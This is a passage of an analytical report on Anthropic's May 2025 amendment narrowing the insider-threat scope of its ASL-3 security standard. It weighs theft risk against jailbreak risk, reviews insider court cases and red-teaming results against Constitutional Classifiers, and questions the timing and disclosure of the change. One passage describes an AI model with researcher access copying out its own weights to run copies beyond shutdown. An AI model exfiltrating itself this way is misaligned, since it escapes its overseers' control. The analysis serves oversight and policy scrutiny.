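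Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the amendment in May 2025, arguing that people might steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons. As models become more valuable, more groups have a reason to steal them. The weights could then spread widely, and the danger would grow as people learned to get more out of the same model. Anthropic's own testing rules allow for part of this by including a margin in case someone steals a model in the months after testing and develops it until it crosses a threshold.

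But a commercial thief has good reasons not to share a stolen model, since a company would lose its advantage if everyone had the model, and publication would help investigators. Greenblatt's scenario therefore requires a second event, such as another theft or a careless buyer. That is quite possible, because people who trade in stolen weights may not guard them well, but wide proliferation is still less likely than theft alone.

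Greenblatt accepted that there was a defensible case for the new standard at CBRN-3, and he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security isn't very important at that level. He noted that Anthropic applies ASL-3 before it is sure that a model needs it. Temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem like a big deal to him.

### How likely a theft would be

To test the premise about small numbers, suppose that 300 people have access to the weights and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of successfully stealing them in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

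1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

That is about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. Both inputs are inventions, and the answer changes greatly with either of them.

| People with access | Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance | Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The bottom row roughly matches the low end of Oliver Habryka's estimate of how many people the exclusion covers if cloud providers' staff count as insiders. Anthropic's premise holds comfortably in the top left of the table and fails in the bottom right. Without a headcount or an estimate of how likely these people are to steal, an outsider cannot tell which cell is closest to the truth.

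The individual chances are also unlikely to stay fixed or independent. A rival might offer money to many researchers in the same month, or a dispute over how the company uses its models might anger a whole team. The chances depend on the controls too. If the old standard had led to controls that stopped nine out of ten thefts that would otherwise succeed, the 3% in the middle of the table would have fallen to 0.3%.

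Anthropic's second premise, that a jailbreak is likelier than theft, can be true even if theft is the larger risk, because a jailbreak can be much shorter-lived. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires the company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, and Anthropic aimed to strengthen its defences within days to weeks of discovering one. It has no way to fix a leak. Suppose that one universal jailbreak a year works for two weeks before Anthropic closes it, and that a published model remains dangerous for two years, until newer public models make it irrelevant. The expected exposure from each year of operation is:

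- Jailbreaks: 1 × 2 weeks = 2 weeks
- Theft: 0.03 × 104 weeks ≈ 3 weeks

The jailbreak is 33 times as likely in this example, yet theft causes more weeks of exposure. This assumes every thief publishes the model. If only one in ten does, theft causes about 0.3 weeks of exposure and Anthropic's conclusion looks right. A jailbreak that nobody reports could also last much longer than two weeks. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a thief would do with the weights, which Anthropic did not discuss in the changelog.

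Greenblatt guessed that the AI models of May 2025 would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no protections at all. This figure averages many years with few or no deaths and an occasional disaster. A 3% chance of a leak that bad would amount to 1,500 expected deaths for each year it lasted. The real figure for a single stolen model should be lower, because many thieves would keep it private and running it takes expensive hardware. Even a tenth of that figure, 150 expected deaths a year, would be hard to call insignificant, though the estimate rests on one person's guess and an invented probability.

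Anthropic might have done better to argue that the safeguards would be too burdensome. Its policy calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, and measures against trusted researchers can slow their work considerably. Greenblatt acknowledged that good security is hard and can make research less efficient. Examples from the discussion of his post included having a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher worked with the weights in a non-basic way, and cutting the offices and data centres off from the internet. A company could reasonably decide that reducing a 3% risk to 0.3% is not worth such measures. But that would mean accepting the risk, whereas Anthropic wrote that these employees did not significantly affect the risk.

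### Court cases about AI company staff

Several court cases between 2024 and 2026 concerned what employees of AI companies took, or allegedly took, from their employers. None involved model weights, but they give some idea of the motives and methods to expect.

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

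A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, though he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

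That leaves an employee who misused his access to start a business, without proven state backing. The May 2025 amendment excluded this kind of thief from the standard's scope if he has access to the weights. The case also suggests that such a thief need not be skilled. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding copied files for about eleven months.

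The punishment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets may not deter many others. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. A leading AI model is worth far more than those sums to a competitor.

The other cases are weaker evidence because no court has established that a theft took place:

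- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through departing staff. In February 2026, the judge found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed the case for good in June, as reported in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI also brought a separate action against a former engineer.
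- OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies the allegations and found no supporting evidence in its own review, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).
- US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, which staff found about two days after someone installed it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

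The engineer in the recording case was not authorized to attend meetings in that room, so the alleged method resembles that of a basic insider. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that prosecutors have cited his "ties to Saudi Arabia", but he is charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a state.

These cases allow a crude check on the invented chance of 1 in 10,000. Suppose 10,000 people at leading AI companies had access to valuable secrets from 2022 to 2026, or about 40,000 person-years. One proven theft gives a yearly rate of 1 in 40,000 per person. If every allegation were true, four thefts would give 1 in 10,000. The number of people is a guess, and thefts that nobody noticed or took to court would raise the rate. But stealing weights may be harder than stealing documents, because the files are much larger and companies guard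 them more closely. Still, the example was not absurdly pessimistic.

The cases also partly support each side on motive. The Ding case and the disputes over departing staff concern commercial advantage, the motive Greenblatt expected. But Ding wanted to use what he took to build a company rather than make it public, and a thief with that aim does little to bring about the wide access that Anthropic feared.

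### Universal jailbreaks since 2025

Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks depends on how well its own safeguards work, since the ASL-3 Deployment Standard exists largely to make universal jailbreaks rare. The better Anthropic meets that standard, the weaker the comparison becomes as a reason for relaxing the ASL-3 Security Standard.

Anthropic had evidence of progress against jailbreaks before the amendment. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in February 2025, describes AI systems that screen what users send to a model and what the model sends back. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it also refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% and performed about as well on artificial tests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the jailbreak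 success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it disclosed that outside testers and its own staff had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had identified fixes for them. The new filters also covered only biological weapons at first, so for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, jailbreaks were probably still a much easier way to get dangerous help than stealing the weights.

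The later public results are better for the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests an improved system against more than 1,700 hours of attacks and reports that no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a demanding definition of a successful attack, because one that got such answers to only seven questions would not count. Anthropic used a lower bar in its report on the deployment safeguards, where it defined the most worrying jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field.

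The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog in June that Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. He also reported that Anthropic classed a jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". Narrow jailbreaks do occur, and Anthropic concedes that no AI system on the market has perfect defences. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in a strict definition of "universal".

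If universal jailbreaks are now as rare as Anthropic's results suggest, theft makes up more of the remaining risk than it did in early 2025. In the earlier example, cutting universal jailbreaks from one a year to one every ten years would reduce the expected exposure from them from 2 weeks to 0.2. Theft would then matter more even if only one thief in ten published the model. The second premise could still be true, but it would no longer support the conclusion that insiders add little.

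Anthropic's comparison of jailbreaks with theft is also too narrow, because it leaves out people with privileged access, who can create or exploit unguarded access to a model without stealing it. The contractors who misused a model that lacked its biological filters in early 2026 needed neither a jailbreak nor the weights.

### Theft and AI research

Anthropic's argument about AI research fits poorly with the rest of its policy. At AI R&D-4, the policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects against theft, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. That is an odd choice of main safeguard if the danger generally has nothing to do with theft. The argument would justify dropping the security requirement altogether as much as it justifies excluding insiders from it.

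Anthropic did add a safeguard that addresses sabotage directly, the affirmative case about misaligned goals. This makes the security requirement less important but leaves its purpose unexplained. Anthropic also did not explain in the changelog why theft had become a minor concern since October 2024, when the company expected to need protection even against states.

Controls on trusted insiders may also help against sabotage by an AI system. A model that does a junior researcher's job needs much of that researcher's access, perhaps including access to the systems that hold its own weights. When Anthropic described an earlier checkpoint for autonomous models, it worried about systems that might earn money and run copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. To do that, a model would normally have to get its weights out of the company. Requiring a second person's approval and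 limiting outgoing data would hinder the model for the same reasons they would hinder a dishonest engineer.

Greenblatt objected that the risk might rise considerably if a hostile or less careful developer stole a model that can replace an entry-level researcher. Such a model is also fast and cheap, and it is better than any human at some narrow tasks, so he thought it could seriously accelerate AI research. He estimated that research would go about 1.5 times as fast with a model just past AI R&D-4. He took *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, to imply that it would go about twice as fast. On these estimates, a thief with enough computing power would make 18 to 24 months of research progress in a year.

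The objection is strong, but Anthropic sells access to its models, so many developers could use one for research without stealing it. Theft adds most for developers that Anthropic would refuse to serve, or that want to retrain the model or avoid monitoring. It would also give them unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. So stealing a model would speed up research by less than the model's total contribution, except for the developers Anthropic most wants to keep away from its models.

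A commenter in the later discussion of Habryka's post argued that poor security might be useful. If competitors can steal the results of a $100 billion training run, companies have less reason to pay for one, and the race between them may slow. Other countries could also examine stolen weights to check whether a secretly developed model threatened them. The commenter called this a terrible substitute for proper audits. Anthropic did not use the argument, which does little to help a company whose policy promises to prevent theft.

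### How long ASL-3 security has to suffice

Greenblatt's more powerful objection, in his view, was that a security standard must be strong enough for the most capable model it covers, not just for one that has barely crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security could still apply until just before a model substantially helped state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerated AI progress. But Anthropic justified the insider exclusion by describing the dangers at CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, where that range begins.

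He estimated that Anthropic might not have to move to ASL-4 security until AI research was going about five times as fast, partly because measurements might lag behind events. That figure looks high if it refers to the pace of software progress. In the calculation behind AI R&D-5, computing power grows 4.2-fold in an average year, while better algorithms and later improvements together contribute 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold. If only the software side speeds up, by a factor of *k*, effective compute reaches the threshold of about 1,000-fold growth when:

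4.2 × 8.4ᵏ = 1,000

This gives a *k* of about 2.6. Even if computing power stopped growing, *k* would be only about 3.2. The real figure could still be closer to five if there were a long delay in measurement, or if acceleration were defined by researchers' output instead of the progress it produces. But the objection doesn't depend on a factor of five. A stolen model that made research 2.6 times as fast would be much more valuable than one that made it 1.5 times as fast, and version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to guard both under a standard that excluded the employees best placed to steal them.

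Greenblatt thought that AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security. He warned that even ASL-4 would not stop a determined effort by a state, and that large gains in AI research could easily motivate one. One possible reply is that less secure companies will build or publish equally capable models anyway, so protecting Anthropic's weights achieves little. He answered that the policy was meant to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed something similar. That standard is fair because Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the policy.

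Models moved well into this range while Anthropic's security target excluded sophisticated insiders. By August 2026, AI progress had accelerated by a factor of close to two, according to METR's calculation, and the exclusion was still in place.

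## Whether the timing was consistent with the policy

Anthropic's policy allowed the company to narrow the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before first applying it. But if the standard already applied to Claude Opus 4 before the amendment of 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to meet the stricter version until then, including its protection against employees with access to the weights. The amendment could not excuse an earlier failure to do so. Whether the standard already applied depends on when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3, and Anthropic has not published that date.

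The policy sets no minimum interval between an amendment and a release. When a reporter asked about a different change on the day of the release, a spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to its formal amendment process, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes under that process, and they also decide whether a model needs ASL-3. They must have been considering a narrower standard before 14 May, and they presumably knew that the first model it would apply to was nearly ready.

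Anthropic had said it might lower its safeguards in one situation, where a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. It did not rely on this clause in May, arguing instead that the dangers did not warrant protection against these insiders.

### The known dates and the missing one

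Anthropic had months of warning that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the company's previous leading model in February 2025, reported a "substantial probability" that it would. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next leading model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to improve them with practice.

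| Date in 2025 | Event | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 | |
| After that release | Anthropic decides to prepare ASL-3 for its next leading model | The date of the decision |
| 31 March | Version 2.1 takes effect | |
| During training | Anthropic tests successive versions of Claude Opus 4 | The dates of the tests |
| Unknown | Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out CBRN-3 | The date of the conclusion |
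| 14 May | Version 2.2 takes effect | When the officers proposed it |
| 22 May | Anthropic activates ASL-3 and releases Claude Opus 4 | When each security control began to work |
| 23 May | Ryan Greenblatt publishes his criticism | |

The missing date probably falls within a period of about twelve weeks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the training data for Claude Opus 4 included web pages from as late as March, so the company is very unlikely to have finished training the model before then. It had reached its conclusion by 22 May. The old standard was in force for all but the last eight days of that period, but companies tend to make formal decisions shortly before a release, so later dates are more likely.

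Anthropic's public statements from May do not narrow the period much. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack its new ASL-3 filters until 18 May, and said only that "some future models may require" ASL-3 protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME earlier that month that the company was trying to be "proactively prepared" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Both statements suggest that the question was still open, but Anthropic might have said the same things after reaching its conclusion, since it was unlikely to announce a finding about an unreleased model's help with bioweapons.

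Version 2.1 is weak evidence of an earlier start. Anthropic added thresholds above ASL-3 on 31 March, a step the policy requires when a model moves to stronger safeguards. But Anthropic may only have been preparing, as it had already decided to do.

### What the policy required from that day

Once Anthropic determines that it cannot show a model is far enough below a threshold, it must treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold. The policy sets conditions for storing a model as well as for deploying it, because someone could steal the weights before release. Claude Opus 4 therefore needed ASL-3 security from the day of the determination, even if that was weeks before the launch.

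If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it had to adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance or delete the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, but they had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy's example of an interim security measure was storing the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network that met the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic expected to delete weights only rarely, because interim measures would usually be available. It also could not train another model of equal or greater capability until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard, but it could do so before implementing the Deployment Standard.

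All these duties start when Anthropic makes a determination, so it has some control over their timing. The main limit is that it should "ideally" finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it fully assessed. For a decision after 14 May to meet that target, Claude Opus 4 must have reached that level of capability after about 14 April. This is possible given the March training data, but Anthropic has not published the date. Because the target is only an ideal, a later decision would not clearly break the policy.

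An outsider could not work out the date from the test results even if Anthropic had dated them. In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3.

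Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released on the same day as Claude Opus 4, despite mixed results. In two tests of long virology tasks, a score below 0.5 would have helped rule out the threshold, and a score above 0.8 would have suggested that the model had crossed it. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and about 0.64. Neither model scored low enough to rule out the threshold on these tests alone, but Anthropic ruled it out for Sonnet 4 on the evidence as a whole and kept that model under ASL-2.

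These judgements may be reasonable, since each test is a poor substitute for a real attempt to build a weapon. But they mean that the duty began when two officers reached a decision, and readers cannot tell from the published scores when that was.

### Whether precaution changes the obligation

Anthropic described the activation of ASL-3 as precautionary, explaining in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than the company is sure a model needs. This might suggest that Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 Security Standard voluntarily and so could not have broken it.

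That defence does not work for the period after Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3. The policy requires the higher standard in exactly that situation, so the precaution is part of the rule. The system card itself lists ASL-3 as the safeguards "required" for Claude Opus 4, although it elsewhere calls the decision precautionary and provisional. (A footnote in the policy does speak of being unable to rule out a risk and therefore "choosing" to implement the safeguards. But the main text commits Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and a loose verb in a footnote is weak evidence of an option not to.)

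The defence is much stronger for the period before the conclusion. Anthropic's earlier decision to prepare ASL-3 for its next model was voluntary and created no duty under the policy. If Anthropic was still testing Claude Opus 4 in April with unfinished controls, it was not necessarily in breach, even if those controls would have failed the old standard.

However, Anthropic's announcement describes the rule more strictly. It says the higher standard is required if a model reaches a threshold "or if we have not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. On that wording, the standard applies until the officers decide that they can rule the threshold out, not only once they decide that they cannot. Claude Opus 4 might then have needed ASL-3 security throughout its testing, most of which probably took place before 14 May.

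The policy's wording should take precedence over a summary in an announcement, and that wording ties the duty to strengthen safeguards to a determination. Applying the summary literally would also be awkward, because every new model would need stronger safeguards until its tests were complete. Still, Anthropic published the summary on the day it first applied these obligations, so a reader could fairly hold the company to the summary's stricter version.

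### Why Greenblatt suspected a breach

Greenblatt saw little reason for Anthropic to change the old insider-threat standard just before the release if its controls already met it. He thought the controls might have met the new standard but not the old one. In that case, Anthropic would have been out of compliance if it had reached its conclusion about CBRN-3 before 14 May and had not taken adequate temporary measures. He called the last-minute change "quite suggestive" of this, but accepted that the company might have complied.

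Anthropic had a strong motive to meet the standard by the release date. As Perrigo noted, Claude was already bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and a company that cannot release new models may lose customers. Anthropic presents this pressure as a strength of the policy because it gives the company a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, but it also gives the company a reason to relax safeguards that are late.

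The timing also has an innocent explanation. A company is likely to read a standard most closely, and notice wording it thinks is wrong, when it is about to apply the standard for the first time. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had changed one of its tests without first updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. It promised to clarify such passages proactively in future. Amending the insider footnote before the release fits that promise.

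The same disclosure also gives some support to Greenblatt, because it shows that Anthropic had previously responded to missed requirements by relaxing them. Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had also not designed the tests in one area to establish a required safety margin, and the new policy dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes and judged the risk minimal.

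Even if Greenblatt is right about the motive, a breach does not follow automatically. Three things must all be true: Anthropic reached its conclusion before 14 May, its controls fell short of the old standard, and its interim measures did not make up the difference. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chances are 60%, 70% and 60%, with each figure taking the earlier conditions as given. The chance of a breach is:

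0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

If the chance of an early conclusion is 20%, the estimate falls to about 8%. The conditions may also affect one another, because a company that knew its controls were inadequate would have a reason to postpone its conclusion. That would make a breach less likely and a deliberate delay more likely.

### Four histories that fit the facts

| What happened before 14 May | Did Anthropic comply? | What would confirm it |
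|---|---|---|
| The controls already met the old standard | Yes | A security assessment measured against version 2.1 |
| Interim measures covered the gap | Yes, if they gave the same assurance | The plan shared with the board and the Trust |
| Anthropic had not yet reached its conclusion | Yes, on the policy's wording | The final Capability Report and the officers' dated decision |
| It had reached its conclusion, and neither the controls nor any interim measures were enough | No | An internal finding of noncompliance |

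Anthropic may have already met the old standard, partly because the standard was vague. Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk" without explaining how to measure it, and requiring a second person to approve access to the weights might have been enough on a generous reading. Anthropic does read its standards flexibly. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges several reasonable interpretations of the requirement to withstand persistent misuse, and rejects the strictest ones because their burdens would be out of proportion to their benefits.

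Anthropic could have interpreted the insider footnote in the same way, since its officers can settle ambiguities in the policy. According to the changelog, the old text "explicitly" excluded only one group, so one could argue that it implicitly excluded others, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a promise to mitigate most insider risk. Anthropic may have amended the text instead because it thought the old wording was too clear to interpret that way, or because it preferred to make the change openly.

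However, Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders and some state attackers needed more investment. This makes it doubtful that the company was highly protected against such insiders in May 2025, though the statement covers state attackers as well as insiders and does not describe the controls at that time.

Anthropic's report on the activation does not resolve the doubt, because Anthropic measured its security against version 2.2. Anthropic had to write a separate Safeguards Report for each required standard, and it published a redacted version of the deployment report, in which it argues that its safeguards meet the standard. The activation report describes the security controls and matches them to the standard's criteria, but it does not argue as directly that they are sufficient. A redacted security report would help only if it also covered the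 old standard or the period before the amendment.

**Interim measures may have covered the gap.** Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic might have used measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep for long. For example, it could have kept the weights only in secure storage, deleting all other copies, until the amendment took effect. He also suggested that a late security review might have found problems, which the company then addressed with temporary measures. That review might have been one of the outside audits of the initial ASL-3 design, but Anthropic did not date the audits or link them to the amendment.

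Such measures would have been difficult to combine with the work under way, because researchers who were still training the model would have needed close access to its weights. Anthropic was also testing several versions of the model, and outside experts and the US and British government institutes for AI safety and security were testing it before release. This testing does not rule out strict storage, since people can test a model through a restricted interface without touching its weights. But even an isolated network would not be enough if the researchers allowed to use it could copy the weights, since the old standard covered them too.

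Anthropic could plausibly have reached its conclusion on or after 14 May, given how it makes these decisions. According to the system card, one team tests the model and writes a report, a separate team criticises it, and the company consults outside experts on the final results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the determination, based partly on tests of release candidates. They could have made it in the last eight days before release.

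However, the evidence must have existed earlier, because the trials, expert testing and review could hardly all have fitted into eight days. Anthropic also put the highest score from any version of the model into its final capabilities report, so a worrying result from an early version would still have counted. By mid-May, the officers probably had good reason to expect that they could not rule out CBRN-3, whether or not they had formally decided it.

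If events happened this way, Anthropic complied with the policy, but the policy has a weakness. Greenblatt thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until after it lowered the standard. There is no evidence of a deliberate delay, and Anthropic might simply have scheduled its final decision close to the launch. A record of when each test result arrived would help to distinguish deliberate delay from ordinary scheduling.

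Anthropic breached the old standard. The breach would have begun when Anthropic reached its conclusion and ended by 14 May, so it could have lasted between a day and about ten weeks. The practical danger was probably small, as even Greenblatt accepted. The breach would matter more if Anthropic had known about the failure and changed the rule instead of reporting it.

The policy requires Anthropic to investigate possible breaches, correct those it confirms and keep a record. The Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly notify the board of any breach that poses a material risk, and may report minor ones in a quarterly summary. An anonymous staff report would be strong evidence of a breach, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence of compliance, because the employees who understood the controls might not have known when the officers reached their conclusion.

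The third history seems the most likely, mainly because formal decisions tend to come at the end of a long review and Anthropic knew that deciding earlier would bring the stricter standard into force. The first is harder to believe given what the company later wrote about its insider defences. There is too little public evidence to rule out any of the four.

### What Anthropic has published since

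In later statements, Anthropic repeated its explanation for activating ASL-3 but did not say when it made the decision. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, published in September 2025, again called the activation precautionary and said the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. "No longer" implies that Anthropic's view had changed, but the company did not say when.

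In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic neither admits nor denies a breach in May 2025. This is weak evidence that there was no breach, because in October 2024 the company disclosed a shortfall as minor as running tests three days late. But that disclosure was part of a review of the policy's first year, and the log contains no similar review of the period when version 2.2 was in force. Anthropic had also promised to publish information periodically about internal reports of possible breaches.

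The policy's yearly outside review is the most obvious way to settle the question. A reviewer could check when the officers made the determination and whether they shared any interim plan. But the review covers only procedure, so it might not establish whether the controls met the old standard. The log does not include any findings from such a review. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure for reporting noncompliance, which gives employees more channels and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation.

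## How the changes were disclosed

Anthropic was fairly open about narrowing its insider-threat standard in May 2025, but it did a poor job of disclosing the promise it abandoned in March 2025. Both times, the short summary on its website left out a fact that readers needed to judge the amendment and could find only in the policy itself.

### The amendment rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version before it takes effect and log "any differences" from the previous one. These rules do not require the company to give reasons, wait for a set period or invite comments.

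Outsiders cannot check the internal steps. Anthropic's public notices of the two amendments did not mention the board's vote or the Trust's opinion. The board had to consult the Trust but did not need its consent, so it could have adopted the insider change over the Trust's objection without telling the public.

Obsolete argued that Anthropic should flag any change significant enough to need the Trust's approval, but the rule requires only consultation with the Trust, and requires it for every change, however small. The Trust influences amendments mainly through its right to appoint directors. According to Obsolete, the Trust was due to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025. That count does not show how many of the four the Trust had chosen.

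Outsiders can partly check whether Anthropic published each version in time. The company lists when each version took effect, but not when it put each document online. *Obsolete* cited version 2.2 on 22 May, so that version was public by then, and archived copies of the website might narrow the date further.

The changelog is the only step that anyone can check in full, by comparing the versions. Taken literally, the duty to record "any differences" covers every change, and Anthropic fell short of it both times. In the March entry, it listed only "key changes" and did not record that it had stopped expecting more than ASL-3 security for a model that automates a junior researcher's job, or that it had cut the phrase on how to measure such automation. In the May entry, it left out the new definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders.

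A redline is a better way to show every altered word than a log, which would be tedious to read. Anthropic's list of versions includes a redline for version 2.2 but not for version 2.1, so a reader who wants to find everything that changed in March has to compare two long documents line by line.

### What each channel disclosed

Anthropic described the amendments on its updates page, which has a short notice for each version, and in the changelog at the end of the policy.

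| Change | Updates page | Changelog | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: new CBRN-4 threshold | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| March: one research threshold becomes two | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| March: promise to define the next level's tests dropped | No | Yes, with reasons | None listed |
| March: lower security expectation for AI R&D-4 | No | No | None listed |
| May: more insiders out of scope | Yes | Yes | Available |
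| May: reasons for excluding them | No, but refers to the changelog | Yes | Available |
| May: "sophisticated" defined by access | No | No | Available |

The changelog and the updates page differ most clearly on the dropped promise. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had adopted a commitment to reconsider its thresholds at every upgrade and, in the next sentence, that it had decided not to keep the older promise. On the updates page, it repeated the first sentence almost word for word and left out the second. The omission could have been an innocent result of shortening the text, but readers of the page did not learn that Anthropic had dropped the older promise.

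Anthropic called both amendments "minor" on its updates page but did not use the word for either in the changelog. On the updates page, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. This description is poor because the amendment also added a threshold and dropped a promise.

Anthropic was more open in the May notice. It quoted the old exclusion, named the groups it now excluded and referred readers to the changelog for details. The main omission was a definition of "sophisticated". Adding a short phrase such as "including anyone who can request access to systems that process model weights" would have let readers see that the change might cover much of the technical staff. Without that phrase, the description "a minor revision, amending a footnote" seems accurate.

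Someone who read the policy itself could also have missed the change, because the executive summary of version 2.2 does not mention it. Anthropic wrote there that it was updating the policy for lessons learned "over the last year", but that passage appears to date from the October 2024 rewrite.

### The Obsolete report on the dropped promise

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. In 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". It now had a model under ASL-3, and Obsolete could not find a definition of ASL-4 in the policy.

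An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of the levels, and to the past versions on the company's website, which are listed with descriptions of major changes. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Obsolete included that reply and corrected its account of the disclosure. The corrected article says that Anthropic's main version history does not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but that a redline linked from the same page discusses it. That redline was probably the one for version 2.2, since Anthropic lists none for version 2.1 and reprints older changelog entries in each new version. A reader commented that the article should also say that Anthropic had replaced the promise with a new commitment and had recorded this in the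 changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website".

Anthropic was right about the thresholds, because CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 mark where it expected or required ASL-4 safeguards. But Obsolete pointed out in response that Anthropic had also promised in 2023 that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level. Anthropic had not put detailed tests of that kind in the policy.

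The article's charge that Anthropic acted quietly is fair for the updates page but not for the changelog. The article did not examine a longer gap in disclosure. Anthropic had already removed the general promise from the text in October 2024, leaving only a narrower promise about ASL-4 thresholds. It described that rewrite under eleven headings in the changelog without mentioning the lost promise. It first acknowledged the loss 167 days later, in the entry for version 2.1.

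The company has also given two different accounts of when the change was made, each only partly right. The spokesperson traced it to October 2024, while the changelog presents it as a decision made for the March 2025 version.

### Whether a company may weaken a rule just before it applies

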